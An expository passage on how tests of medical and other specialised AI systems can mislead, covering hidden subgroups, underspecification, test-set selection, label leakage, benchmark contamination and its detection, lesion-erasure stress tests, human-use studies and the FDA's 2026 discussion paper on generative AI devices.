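Someone who knows which hospital each image came from can find site cues. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for failures in subgroups that the dataset did not record. One of their models detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on the NIH's public chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

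The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and the researchers scored the same model on each group. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The main reason to buy such software is to find a pneumothorax early, because it can be fatal if untreated.

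A model can fail on a hidden subgroup even without a misleading cue like the drain. The researchers also examined a hip-fracture detector with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of one uncommon type and 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so missing about four of them hardly affected the average. In a third dataset, of limbs and joints, the labels themselves were unreliable for one subgroup, because they marked only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. The model's AUROC was 0.76 on that subgroup and 0.91 overall.

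Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups:

- Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This finds only what the experts thought of, and new treatments can make the list out of date.
- An expert can look through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This takes less labour but can miss a rare subgroup.
- A program can sort the test images into clusters by the model's internal representation of them, and compare the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains and 84% in the low-error one, so an analyst would have had a strong hint. For the limbs and joints, the clusters barely separated the subgroups.

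A later paper, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), explains why clustering can fail. Training pushes a network to ignore features that are irrelevant to the answer, such as how a machine processed the image. If the network's internal representation leaves those features out, clusters built on it cannot reveal errors that depend on them. The usual alternative, slicing test results by recorded attributes such as age and sex, also misses these errors because hospital records do not contain the relevant features.

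### Underspecification

Using the hospital as a cue raised the test score of Zech's network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure that occurs even without such a gain in test score. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave very differently on other data.

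Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.6 with *D* = 2.5 give growth of 0.2 a day. The two fit the early data equally well, however much is collected in those weeks, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 6%.

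In a second example, which used data from real patients, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group, and the 1,000 models differed only in which variant they used from each group. They did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, who resembled the training population, but their scores varied far more on "non-British" participants. A model's rank on the British test was only weakly related to its rank on the non-British test (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The standard way of choosing variants was slightly better than random choice on the British test but no better on the non-British test, so an auditor could not have used the usual test results to pick the model that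 did best on non-British participants.

For large neural networks, the researchers could not construct equivalent models by hand. Instead, they retrained each network several times, changing only something minor such as the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on standard tests, then ran stress tests on all of them. They found underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. A few retrained copies are a small sample of the possible models, so the method can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out.

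The spread in results between copies of a model helps an auditor find the cause of a failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so every good copy of the model should use it and fail when it is absent, and fixing the problem requires different data. If instead some copies pass a stress test and others fail, the training data can produce a sound model, and the developer can use the stress test to choose one.

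Underspecification also limits how long an audit result stays valid. A maker who retrains a product on the same data with the same code may get the same score on the standard test but a different result on portable X-rays. The stress test therefore has to be repeated after retraining, even if the maker considers the product unchanged.

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into three types. A stratified test compares subgroups of one test set, as with the chest drains, and a shifted test uses data from a different distribution, as with Indiana's X-rays. A contrastive test changes one feature of a single case and checks whether the output changes when it should not. An auditor could erase the metal token from an X-ray and run the model again. This shows whether the model responds to the token, which its average performance on a new hospital's images does not show.

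### One hospital group's own X-rays

A hospital can run such an experiment before it uses a product. *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, tested four chest X-ray classifiers at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Ontario. One classifier, from an outside developer, was being considered for triage, where it would flag abnormal X-rays so that radiologists read them sooner. The researchers trained the other three on public datasets.

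The test set had 410 images. The first 250 were the most recent standard front-facing chest X-rays, which approximates the consecutive selection described earlier. The researchers chose the other 160 to be difficult or risky: images of poor quality, critical findings, unusual findings, images with only one abnormality, and pneumothoraces with and without chest tubes.

| Classifier | Sensitivity, 250 recent images | Specificity, 250 recent images | Sensitivity, 40 critical findings | Sensitivity, 20 unusual findings | Sensitivity, 20 single findings |
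|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside developer's | 75.2% | 82.9% | 52.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on CheXpert | 70.9% | 87.0% | 50.0% | 35% | 30% |
| Trained on NIH images | 64.6% | 88.6% | 45.0% | 30% | 35% |
| Trained on MIMIC-CXR | 52.8% | 95.1% | 37.5% | 25% | 15% |

The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. On the recent images, the product missed about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, six times the share the developer's figure implied. Sensitivity fell by 20.7 percentage points (95% interval 13.5 to 29.1), so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. For critical findings, it fell by 43.4 points. All four classifiers missed a clear case of air in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

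Some of the gap may reflect differences in what counted as abnormal. The product was designed to detect ten conditions of the lungs and the space around them, while the hospital's radiologists could report anything, including a bullet or a heart on the wrong side. Misses outside the ten conditions would still have delayed patients, because the hospital planned to use the software to sort patients with "any abnormality". The difference in scope is less likely to explain the missed critical findings, because the researchers searched for those with terms such as "pneumothorax" and "metastasis".

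The study also repeated the chest-drain comparison, with 20 images in each group. The developer's product flagged 60% of the pneumothoraces with a tube and 60% of those without. The classifiers trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR did better with a tube, by 10 and 20 points, and the one trained on NIH images did worse, by 10. These results don't refute Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, because with 20 images the interval around 60% runs from 36% to 81%, so the comparison could have missed a large gap. The task was also easier in one respect, since a classifier of this kind counts as correct if it flags the image for any reason.

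### Newer models

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) still gives hidden subgroups as one explanation for why medical imaging systems do well on average but fail on important cases, and adds that the failures often don't match the attributes developers have recorded. The clearest recent measurements are in *Comp2Comp* (Rao, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), which reports the full test results behind two AI products that the FDA cleared in 2025. Makers seldom publish these results. One product looks for aneurysms, bulges that can burst, by measuring the widest point of the abdominal aorta (the main artery of the belly) on CT scans taken for any reason.

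On 258 scans, the product's measurements differed from the mean of three radiologists' measurements by an average of 1.58 mm, within the preset limit of 2.0 mm. The average error was 3.09 mm on the 15 scans made with an X-ray tube voltage below 100 kilovolts. Such scans were also rare in training. Of the 1,204 training scans with a voltage listed in the paper, 20 used 80 kilovolts and the rest used 100 or more. A modern, cleared product can therefore still be much less accurate on cases that were scarce in its training data, although 15 scans give only a rough estimate of the error.

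This effect is harder to test for in general-purpose models when they perform badly on all the images. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, published in 2026, scored models that accept images and text on intensive-care X-rays. For findings related to pneumothorax, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.500 on both good-quality and poor-quality images, the same as guessing. Because the models did no better than guessing on the good images, the comparison can't show whether poor image quality lowers accuracy. Both groups of images also contained few positive cases.

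None of these results measures how strongly a 2026 model relies on site cues, or how much it changes when its maker retrains it. Zech's and D'Amour's figures apply only to the models they tested. But the mechanisms behind those figures depend on the training data and the test, so a newer design alone does not remove them.

### How building a test set removes cases

In these experiments, researchers changed the test data on purpose. Ordinary decisions about quality, cost and scope also affect what goes into a test set, and three papers from 2026 describe those decisions in enough detail to trace their effects.

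**Narrowing the claim**

Rao and colleagues also ran the aorta product on 39 scans of patients with an endograft, a tube that surgeons place inside an aneurysm to reinforce the artery. The mean error was 3.96 mm, twice the limit. After seeing that the results were not good enough, the researchers left these scans out of the main analysis and the application to the FDA. The product's intended use covers only adults who have not had abdominal aortic surgery.

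Pooling the 39 endograft scans with the other 258 would have given a mean error of 1.89 mm, still under the limit. But the upper end of the 95% interval would have been roughly 2.2 mm, and the study was planned to keep it below 2.0 mm. The pooled result would therefore have looked tolerable while hiding a serious failure. Reporting the endografts separately was more informative than pooling them, and excluding them from the intended use is a defensible response to a known weakness.

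Someone still has to enforce the exclusion. The automatic checks that Rao and colleagues describe cover the orientation of the scan and whether the software can find the right vertebrae, but not whether the patient has an endograft. A hospital that runs the software on every abdominal CT would have to filter out these patients itself, and could not tell from the main result how large the errors would be if it didn't. Rao and colleagues note that manufacturers need not put all study details in the FDA's public summaries.

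The researchers also excluded saccular aneurysms, which bulge from one side of the aorta, from training, testing and intended use. They did so because the software fits an ellipse to each slice of the aorta and takes the shorter axis as the diameter. This works if the aorta is roughly a cylinder, but for a one-sided bulge the shorter axis may be far too small. Excluding these aneurysms was a sensible limit on the claim, but the test provides no estimate of the software's error on them.

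The 258 scans in the study by Rao and colleagues came from a Brazilian company, two American health systems and a data broker, a firm that sells records collected by others. The researchers name the first three sources but say only that the broker's scans came from North Carolina. Readers therefore cannot tell how many hospitals supplied those scans or how the broker chose them, and the group's average could hide an error specific to one hospital. However, the broker did provide 65 scans from a place that had supplied no training data. The mean error on them was 1.50 mm, near the middle of the range for the other sources (1.24 to 1.86 mm).

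They also chose patients so that at least 30% had an aneurysm, far more than a hospital would expect among ordinary CT scans. This raised the product's average error in the test, because its mean error was 2.22 mm on aneurysms and 1.21 mm on other aortas. A hospital where 5% of scans showed an aneurysm would expect an average of about 1.26 mm. Without this selection, the test would have included too few aneurysms to reveal the difference.

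**Requiring a confirmed answer.** The second product Rao and colleagues tested flags low bone density on CT scans. To score it, they needed patients who had also had a DXA scan, the standard X-ray test of bone density, within six months. That gave them 371 patients, 83% of them women. The product had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 78.4%.

The software's main use is to find people who have not been sent for a DXA scan. Doctors order DXA scans for patients they already suspect are at risk, so the test set leaves out the people the software is for. Men are the obvious example. The test set had 63, and Rao and colleagues cite a finding that only 6% of men who break a bone because of fragility have had a screening scan. If the software makes more errors among people without a doctor's referral, this test cannot detect it. The defence is that the software's output cannot be reliably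 checked without a DXA result, and scanning a random sample of CT patients would require a new study and expose each patient to a small dose of radiation.

**Keeping the cases on which experts agree.** *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test set called REVEAL-CXR. The researchers started with 13,735 chest X-rays and their reports. They used two language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, to convert the reports into labels from a set of 12, and sampled 1,000 images that had at least one label. Three radiologists reviewed each image and said whether they agreed with the suggested labels. The researchers kept the 381 images for which at least two of the three agreed completely with the labels, and then chose 200, favouring rare findings and images with several findings.

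The filter removes images on which experts disagree, and with them any errors a model would make on those images. Airspace opacity, a hazy or white area that can indicate pneumonia, was by far the most common finding and had the lowest agreement, so doubtful opacities are probably rarer in the final set than in a hospital. The filter could also remove an image because a language model had misread its report, even if all three radiologists would have made the same diagnosis.

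Wei and colleagues say that cases on which experts disagree are valuable because hard examples reveal a model's limits. But an auditor needs a correct answer to count errors, and scoring against a disputed label would penalise some models for being correct. The researchers kept some information about disagreement by recording whether two or all three radiologists had agreed. An auditor could also keep the disputed images, report them separately and compare the model with the range of expert opinions.

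The requirement for at least one label had a larger effect, because it excluded every X-ray without an abnormality. A model that reported disease in every image would therefore produce no false alarms on healthy patients in this test. At the Ontario hospitals, about half of all chest X-rays were normal. At least 169 of the 200 images came from hospital inpatients, so the set is also a poor guide to errors in an outpatient clinic. The selection is reasonable for Wei and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare models on a small set of informative cases.

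Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, used 15,000 examinations from ReXGradient-160K, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. To save computation, they used only the first two of the collection's archive files. They found that their test patients were younger than those in the whole collection by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be about four years if ages varied as much as in Zech's hospitals.

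An age difference of that size probably changes an average only slightly. The researchers' lack of usable information on hospital, scanner manufacturer or ethnicity is a more serious problem. If the first two files contained few images from some hospital, the results would miss the model's errors on that hospital's images, and nobody could tell. Shahid and Iqbal acknowledge this and do not claim that their results hold for the full collection. Drawing at random from all the files would have avoided the problem, but it would have required downloading and processing far more data.

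### When the test supplies the answer

A test set can contain the right cases and still fail to test the task if the input includes information that the system would not have in use. Shahid and Iqbal studied this kind of leakage in their main experiment. Their models predicted five findings, such as fluid around the lung, and a program extracted the correct answers from the radiologist's finished report. The researchers gave models different inputs and compared the average AUROC over the five findings.

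| Input | Available before a radiologist reads the X-ray? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One image | Yes | 0.643 |
| Two images | Yes | 0.694 |
| The stated reason for the X-ray | Yes | 0.749 |
| Two images and the stated reason | Yes | 0.780 |
| The finished report, without images | No | 0.979 |
| The finished report, with names of findings and related phrases removed | No | 0.973 |

The last two models had access to the text from which the answers came, so their scores measure how well they recovered a radiologist's conclusion and would not reveal an inability to read X-rays. Removing the obvious words barely helped, because a report also conveys a finding through its location, severity and treatment. This differs from contamination in that the case itself contains the answer, and the model may never have seen the case before.

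The stated reason for the X-ray is a harder case, because a doctor writes it before anyone reads the image and a product could legitimately use it. Yet a model that used only this text scored higher than one that used two images. An auditor testing the combined system would not know how much of its performance depended on what the referring doctor wrote, and the system might do worse at a clinic where doctors write less. The stated reasons were also slightly longer in the selected files than in the full collection, which could have favoured the models that used them.

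Labels taken from reports let researchers use thousands of examinations when radiologists could label only hundreds. But testing a model against these labels measures its agreement with the reports, and Shahid and Iqbal decline to call any of their results diagnostic accuracy.

### From an error rate to a number of errors

All these experiments estimate how a model performs on a kind of case, but not how common that kind is in use. If staff ignored the exclusion and ran the aorta software on everyone, and 1% of patients had endografts, the mean error would be 1.60 mm, close to the published figure. In a clinic that followed up surgical patients, where half might have endografts, it would be 2.77 mm. The 39 endograft scans are equally consistent with both proportions. Likewise, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the model's AUROC on pneumothoraces without drains, but we cannot estimate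 from their test set how many such patients an emergency department receives.

The Ontario study comes closest to supplying both numbers, because its 250 recent images arrived in roughly their natural proportions. Half of its critical findings were the latest ones from the emergency department, but the researchers picked the other half for important conditions, so the 52.5% sensitivity applies to a mix that they created. They estimated that collecting all 410 images from routine work would take six months for more than 80% of them and up to three years for the rarest. This gives a rough idea of how uncommon some cases are at hospitals that take about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. However, the estimate relies on searches of radiologists' reports, and such searches can find only cases that a radiologist noticed and described in the expected words.

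## General-purpose models in specialised tasks

The company behind the invented X-ray software could tell an auditor which images it had trained on. Many newer products run on a general-purpose model, which another company trained on a very large collection of text and images and sells for almost any task. A hospital might use one to summarise referral letters, and an airline might use one to answer staff questions about ground procedures. The model's maker seldom discloses the training data, so neither the product's seller nor the auditor can tell which cases differ from it.

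Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring procedure, are easy to obtain but the most exposed to contamination. The cases that would best test a specialised use, such as one hospital's records or notes on a rare operation, are few and mostly private. An auditor who uses public exam questions instead is testing the model on the kind of material it was trained on most.

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the test questions, answers all of those correctly, and gets a share *a* of unfamiliar questions right. Its score is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*. If *c* is 40% and *a* is 70%, the score is 82%. A second model that has memorised nothing and gets 82% of unfamiliar questions right has the same score, but only the second is likely to keep that score on new questions.

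### Detecting contamination from outside

An auditor who doesn't have the training data can look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three ways of doing this on 25 models. The makers of most of these models had disclosed enough about their training for the researchers to check the results.

*LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect test set with a reference set that was certainly not in the model's training data. Text from the training data is usually more predictable to the model than other text. The difference is too small to show whether the model was trained on a single text, so the auditor combines several measures of predictability over many texts and runs a significance test. The two sets must come from the same distribution. If the reference questions are harder, the suspect set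 will look more predictable for that reason alone.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own reference set instead of requiring a ready-made one. The auditor trains a small model on half of the suspect texts and uses it to write artificial endings for the other half. One classifier is trained to distinguish the real endings from the artificial ones using only the text, and a second also uses the audited model's predictability scores. If the second classifier does better, the audited model was probably trained on the real texts.

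**CoDeC** measures a model's confidence on a text twice, once with the text alone and once with another example from the same dataset before it. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the example usually raises confidence because it reveals the format and vocabulary. If the dataset was in the training data, the example adds little and may lower confidence. The contamination score is the share of texts on which the example lowers the model's confidence. A dataset scoring above 0.8 is considered contaminated, and one scoring below 0.6 is considered clean.

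Together the three methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 evaluations when the researchers had a reference set from the same distribution. It did worse on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. OLMo 2 had been trained on the training questions of the public benchmark GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. Dataset Inference flagged all three at every model size, perhaps because a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. It was right in 12 of 18 evaluations on OLMo 2, while an auditor who always answered "not trained on" would have been right in 15.

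The results on medical models matter most for a hospital. Seven such models, including two sizes of Google's MedGemma, had been trained on the training questions of MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, another collection of exam questions. Dataset Inference detected 4 of these 14 known exposures, all to MedMCQA, and raised no false alarms on the test questions, so it was right in 18 of 28 evaluations. CoDeC was right in only 11, partly because many of its scores were inconclusive.

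Training on a benchmark's published training questions is legitimate and does not contaminate its test questions. But if a method misses exposure that a maker has disclosed, an auditor can't use it to clear a model whose maker discloses nothing. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is also less accurate when text is limited. It was right in 12 of 32 evaluations on samples the size of a typical benchmark, and in 23 of 32 when the researchers used artificial texts from a model trained on far more text.

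Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and better tuning might improve the results. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, so the methods may behave differently on the leading commercial models. CoDeC also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which an outside auditor may not be able to get. The researchers conclude that statistical detection can supplement disclosure of the training data but cannot yet replace it.

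### Finding cases the model has not seen

An auditor who cannot tell which old cases a model was trained on can instead look for cases it could not have been trained on. These cases come from four main sources.

| Source of cases | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the auditor keeps private | The same questions can serve for many models. | Outsiders cannot check the questions or the answer key. Running the test through a provider's interface also shows the questions to the provider. |
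| Cases dated after the model's training | Anyone can check the dates, and secrecy is unnecessary. | The maker has to state when training ended and keep the model fixed. The cases may be recent but of a familiar kind. |
| Rewritten versions of old cases | The auditor can compare scores on the old and new versions. | Someone has to establish the new right answer, and the new version may be harder. |
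| The user's own records | They come closest to the deployment distribution. | Privacy rules limit their use, many lack a confirmed answer, and the result may hold only for that user. |

Makers may also update a model with data from its users, which could include earlier test cases. McKinney and colleagues therefore suggest testing a locked version. They also warn of leakage like that from the radiology reports. In a sepsis test, for example, a record that already mentions antibiotics reveals that a doctor suspected an infection.

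Tax law is well suited to rewritten test questions because a program can recalculate the correct answers. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used SARA, a public set of 376 short tax cases. Some require the model to calculate how much tax a person owes, and the others require it to judge whether a statement about the case is true. The researchers first estimated each model's exposure to SARA by asking it to pick out an original case from reworded copies, correcting for guessing and any preference for certain positions in the list. They then changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, the numbers in the tax rules, or both. The table gives accuracy on true-or-false questions that require arithmetic.

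| Model | Estimated contamination | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0% | 98% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

The three models with the highest contamination estimates lost 13 to 26 percentage points, while the two older models lost none. Rewording the cases without changing any numbers made little difference, so unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the drop. An auditor with only the original scores would have ranked Gemini 3 Pro 19 points above GPT-4.1, but it scored 9 points below GPT-4.1 when both the cases and the rules were changed.

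Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the rewriting itself may account for part of the drop. The researchers made the false statements in the new cases wrong by only about 1–5% of the tax, which may be harder to spot than the errors in the original set. They also generated the new answers from a coded version of the tax rules and checked only some of the new cases by hand. Wherever the code differed from the written rules, a model that read the written rules correctly would be marked wrong.

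This second problem also affects the remedy that Kordjamshidi and colleagues recommend, in which the model only translates a case into code and a separate program applies the rules. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96–98% on every version this way. But that program uses the same coded rules as the answer key, so the score would not fall if those rules differed from the written ones.

In medicine, rewriting is harder still. Changing a patient's age or blood pressure can change the diagnosis, and no program can recalculate it.

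### An aviation test, and one airport manual

A public test can still reveal weaknesses in a specialised field. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations and aviation rules. GPT-5.5 scored highest in their June 2026 results, at 82.7%, though these results do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Aviation professionals at a conference averaged about 95%, but they were a small group of volunteers who answered only some of the questions.

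The overall score again depends on the mix of cases. Across the 31 models tested on the current version, the average error rate was 23% on ground operations and 53% on US regulations. Ground operations make up half of the questions and US regulations a sixth, so an airline whose staff asked mostly about US rules should expect many more errors than the overall score suggests. Only four questions concern complex situations on the ground, too few for a useful estimate.

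Flaws in the test account for part of the 53%. Every model was marked wrong on the same nine questions, but on two of them the models were right and the answer key was wrong. Brooker and Hughes suspect a few more such errors, and four other questions on US rules refer to figures that the models did not receive. Brooker and Hughes therefore treat 53% as an upper bound. If many independent models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key should be checked.

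When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may still be right. One of the nine questions asked where an airport's manual requires safety cones around an arriving aircraft. The manual requires a cone under the tail, but nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice. A general-purpose model was probably trained on many descriptions of common practice but rarely or never on that manual. It can therefore fail where a site's rules differ from common practice, and a test of general knowledge of aviation would not reveal this.

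The questions come from public manuals and standards, and the test set has been public since 2025, so contamination is possible. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 73.3%. Brooker and Hughes consider the good scores of small, older models consistent with some contamination. They are preparing a harder, private set of questions.

### What exam scores leave out

Even without contamination, an exam score may be a poor guide to a model's performance in practice. McKinney and colleagues describe exam questions such as those in MedQA as an early signal, one that measures factual recall more than usefulness in real care. Such questions usually describe one moment, whereas doctors gather information and revise their views over time.

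Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". They kept 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that works out the diagnosis should find that it is missing from the list, while a model that matches familiar questions to familiar answers may pick a wrong diagnosis. All six models tested scored lower on the changed questions, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

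These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now outdated. The change may also make a question harder for anyone, because the candidate must reject every diagnosis on the list instead of recognising the best one. The two models whose scores fell least were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as most leading models now do.

**Erasing the lesion**

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion, such as a polyp in a colonoscopy or a tumour on a brain scan. A program erased each lesion and filled the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, it did the same to a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. The researchers asked the models the same yes-or-no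 question about each version, such as whether the image shows a polyp. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer after the lesion is erased but not after the control edit.

The researchers tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows five of them and MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on images of this kind. The last column comes from 288 other, unedited images without a lesion.

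| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Reported a finding after the erasure | Reported a finding on lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

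The nine commercial models were right on 83–89% of the images with a lesion, but they still reported the finding on 41–62% of the images where the lesion had been erased. The two Gemini models differed by less than one percentage point on images with a lesion and by 20 points on images with the lesion erased, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed a large difference between them.

Some questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" could be correct if the image contained another one. On questions that named the finding, the models still reported it on 38–54% of erased images. None of them reported a finding when the researchers substituted a plain grey picture, so their answers did depend on the image. Cautionary instructions and the highest reasoning settings did not remove the problem in the three models tested this way.

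The experiment's main weakness is that the program may not have erased every trace of a lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which ones the program had edited, and they still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). Incomplete erasure therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but 20 images give only a rough estimate, and more radiologists are still reading the images.

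MedScope-4B shows that a model can pass one stress test without improving on other cases. It did far better than the commercial models on the erased images, but on images with a lesion from four other datasets it was right only 47.6% of the time, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than its base model. A later version that was also trained on unedited images did much better on such pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

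**The person using the model**

Exams also don't test how people use a model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, who had to say what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

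When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Many participants left out important details, and they did not always take up the models' correct suggestions. Neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the study's lesson for test design applies to any model. If the intended users are patients, a test that supplies a complete, well-written case leaves out part of the task.

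General-purpose models have also done well with real patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o read the clinicians' notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

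The British and Kenyan studies both used GPT-4o, but their results are compatible because different kinds of people used the model. In Nairobi, a trained clinician examined the patient, wrote the notes and decided whether a warning made sense. In the British study, a member of the public had to decide what to tell the model and how to interpret its answer. An audit therefore could not use either study as a substitute for the other.

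### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it might evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It places no duties on manufacturers, and the FDA says it does not describe the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

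The FDA's starting point is that the manufacturer must test the finished device. A score for the underlying general-purpose model, or foundation model, would not be enough, because the manufacturer adds instructions, data sources and filters that change what users see. The foundation model's developer may also update it without the manufacturer's involvement, and Covington notes that the FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect such updates.

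The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, gives a detailed account of the FDA's approach in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The approach is loosely based on how doctors qualify, since a test can't cover every question a user might type, just as an exam can't cover every situation a doctor might meet. The FDA therefore suggests testing a range of competencies first and then confirming the results in more realistic settings. Devices that act more independently, or whose errors could do more harm, would need more evidence.

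The first step, which the FDA calls benchmarking, has ten elements.

| Group | Elements | Example of what a test would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty | Whether the device sends too few or too many people to emergency care |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Whether it adjusts a dose for weight or kidney function |
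| Generalisability | Consistency; performance across subgroups | Whether rewording a question, or speaking with another accent, changes the result |
| Acting through tools | Planning and carrying out tasks safely | Whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible step |

The two generalisability elements come closest to testing for distribution shift. As Innolitics describes them, they cover wording, repeated use, long conversations, demographics, accents and literacy, but not differences between hospitals. A device could presumably pass both and still misread the records of a hospital that uses unfamiliar abbreviations.

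Manufacturers would have a better chance of finding such failures in the second step, clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

1. A retrospective evaluation runs the device on past patients' data.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device processes current cases but the staff treating the patients do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and use the device.
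4. Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study follows the device in use, sometimes with random assignment.

A shadow deployment draws its cases from the deployment distribution, at least at the participating sites. Actors playing patients can expose problems in conversation that an exam misses, but perhaps only if they are as vague and forgetful as real patients. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

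The FDA also says that public benchmarks may be contaminated, unrepresentative of real use, or "saturated", meaning that most models score so highly that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. According to Innolitics, the agency is nevertheless considering benchmarks that many manufacturers would share. These would make scores comparable, but the more often developers use the same questions, the harder it is to keep those questions out of training data.

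**The master file and the comments**

The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" for models whose training data is undisclosed. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, including where the training data came from, how the model fails on health questions and when the developer will announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

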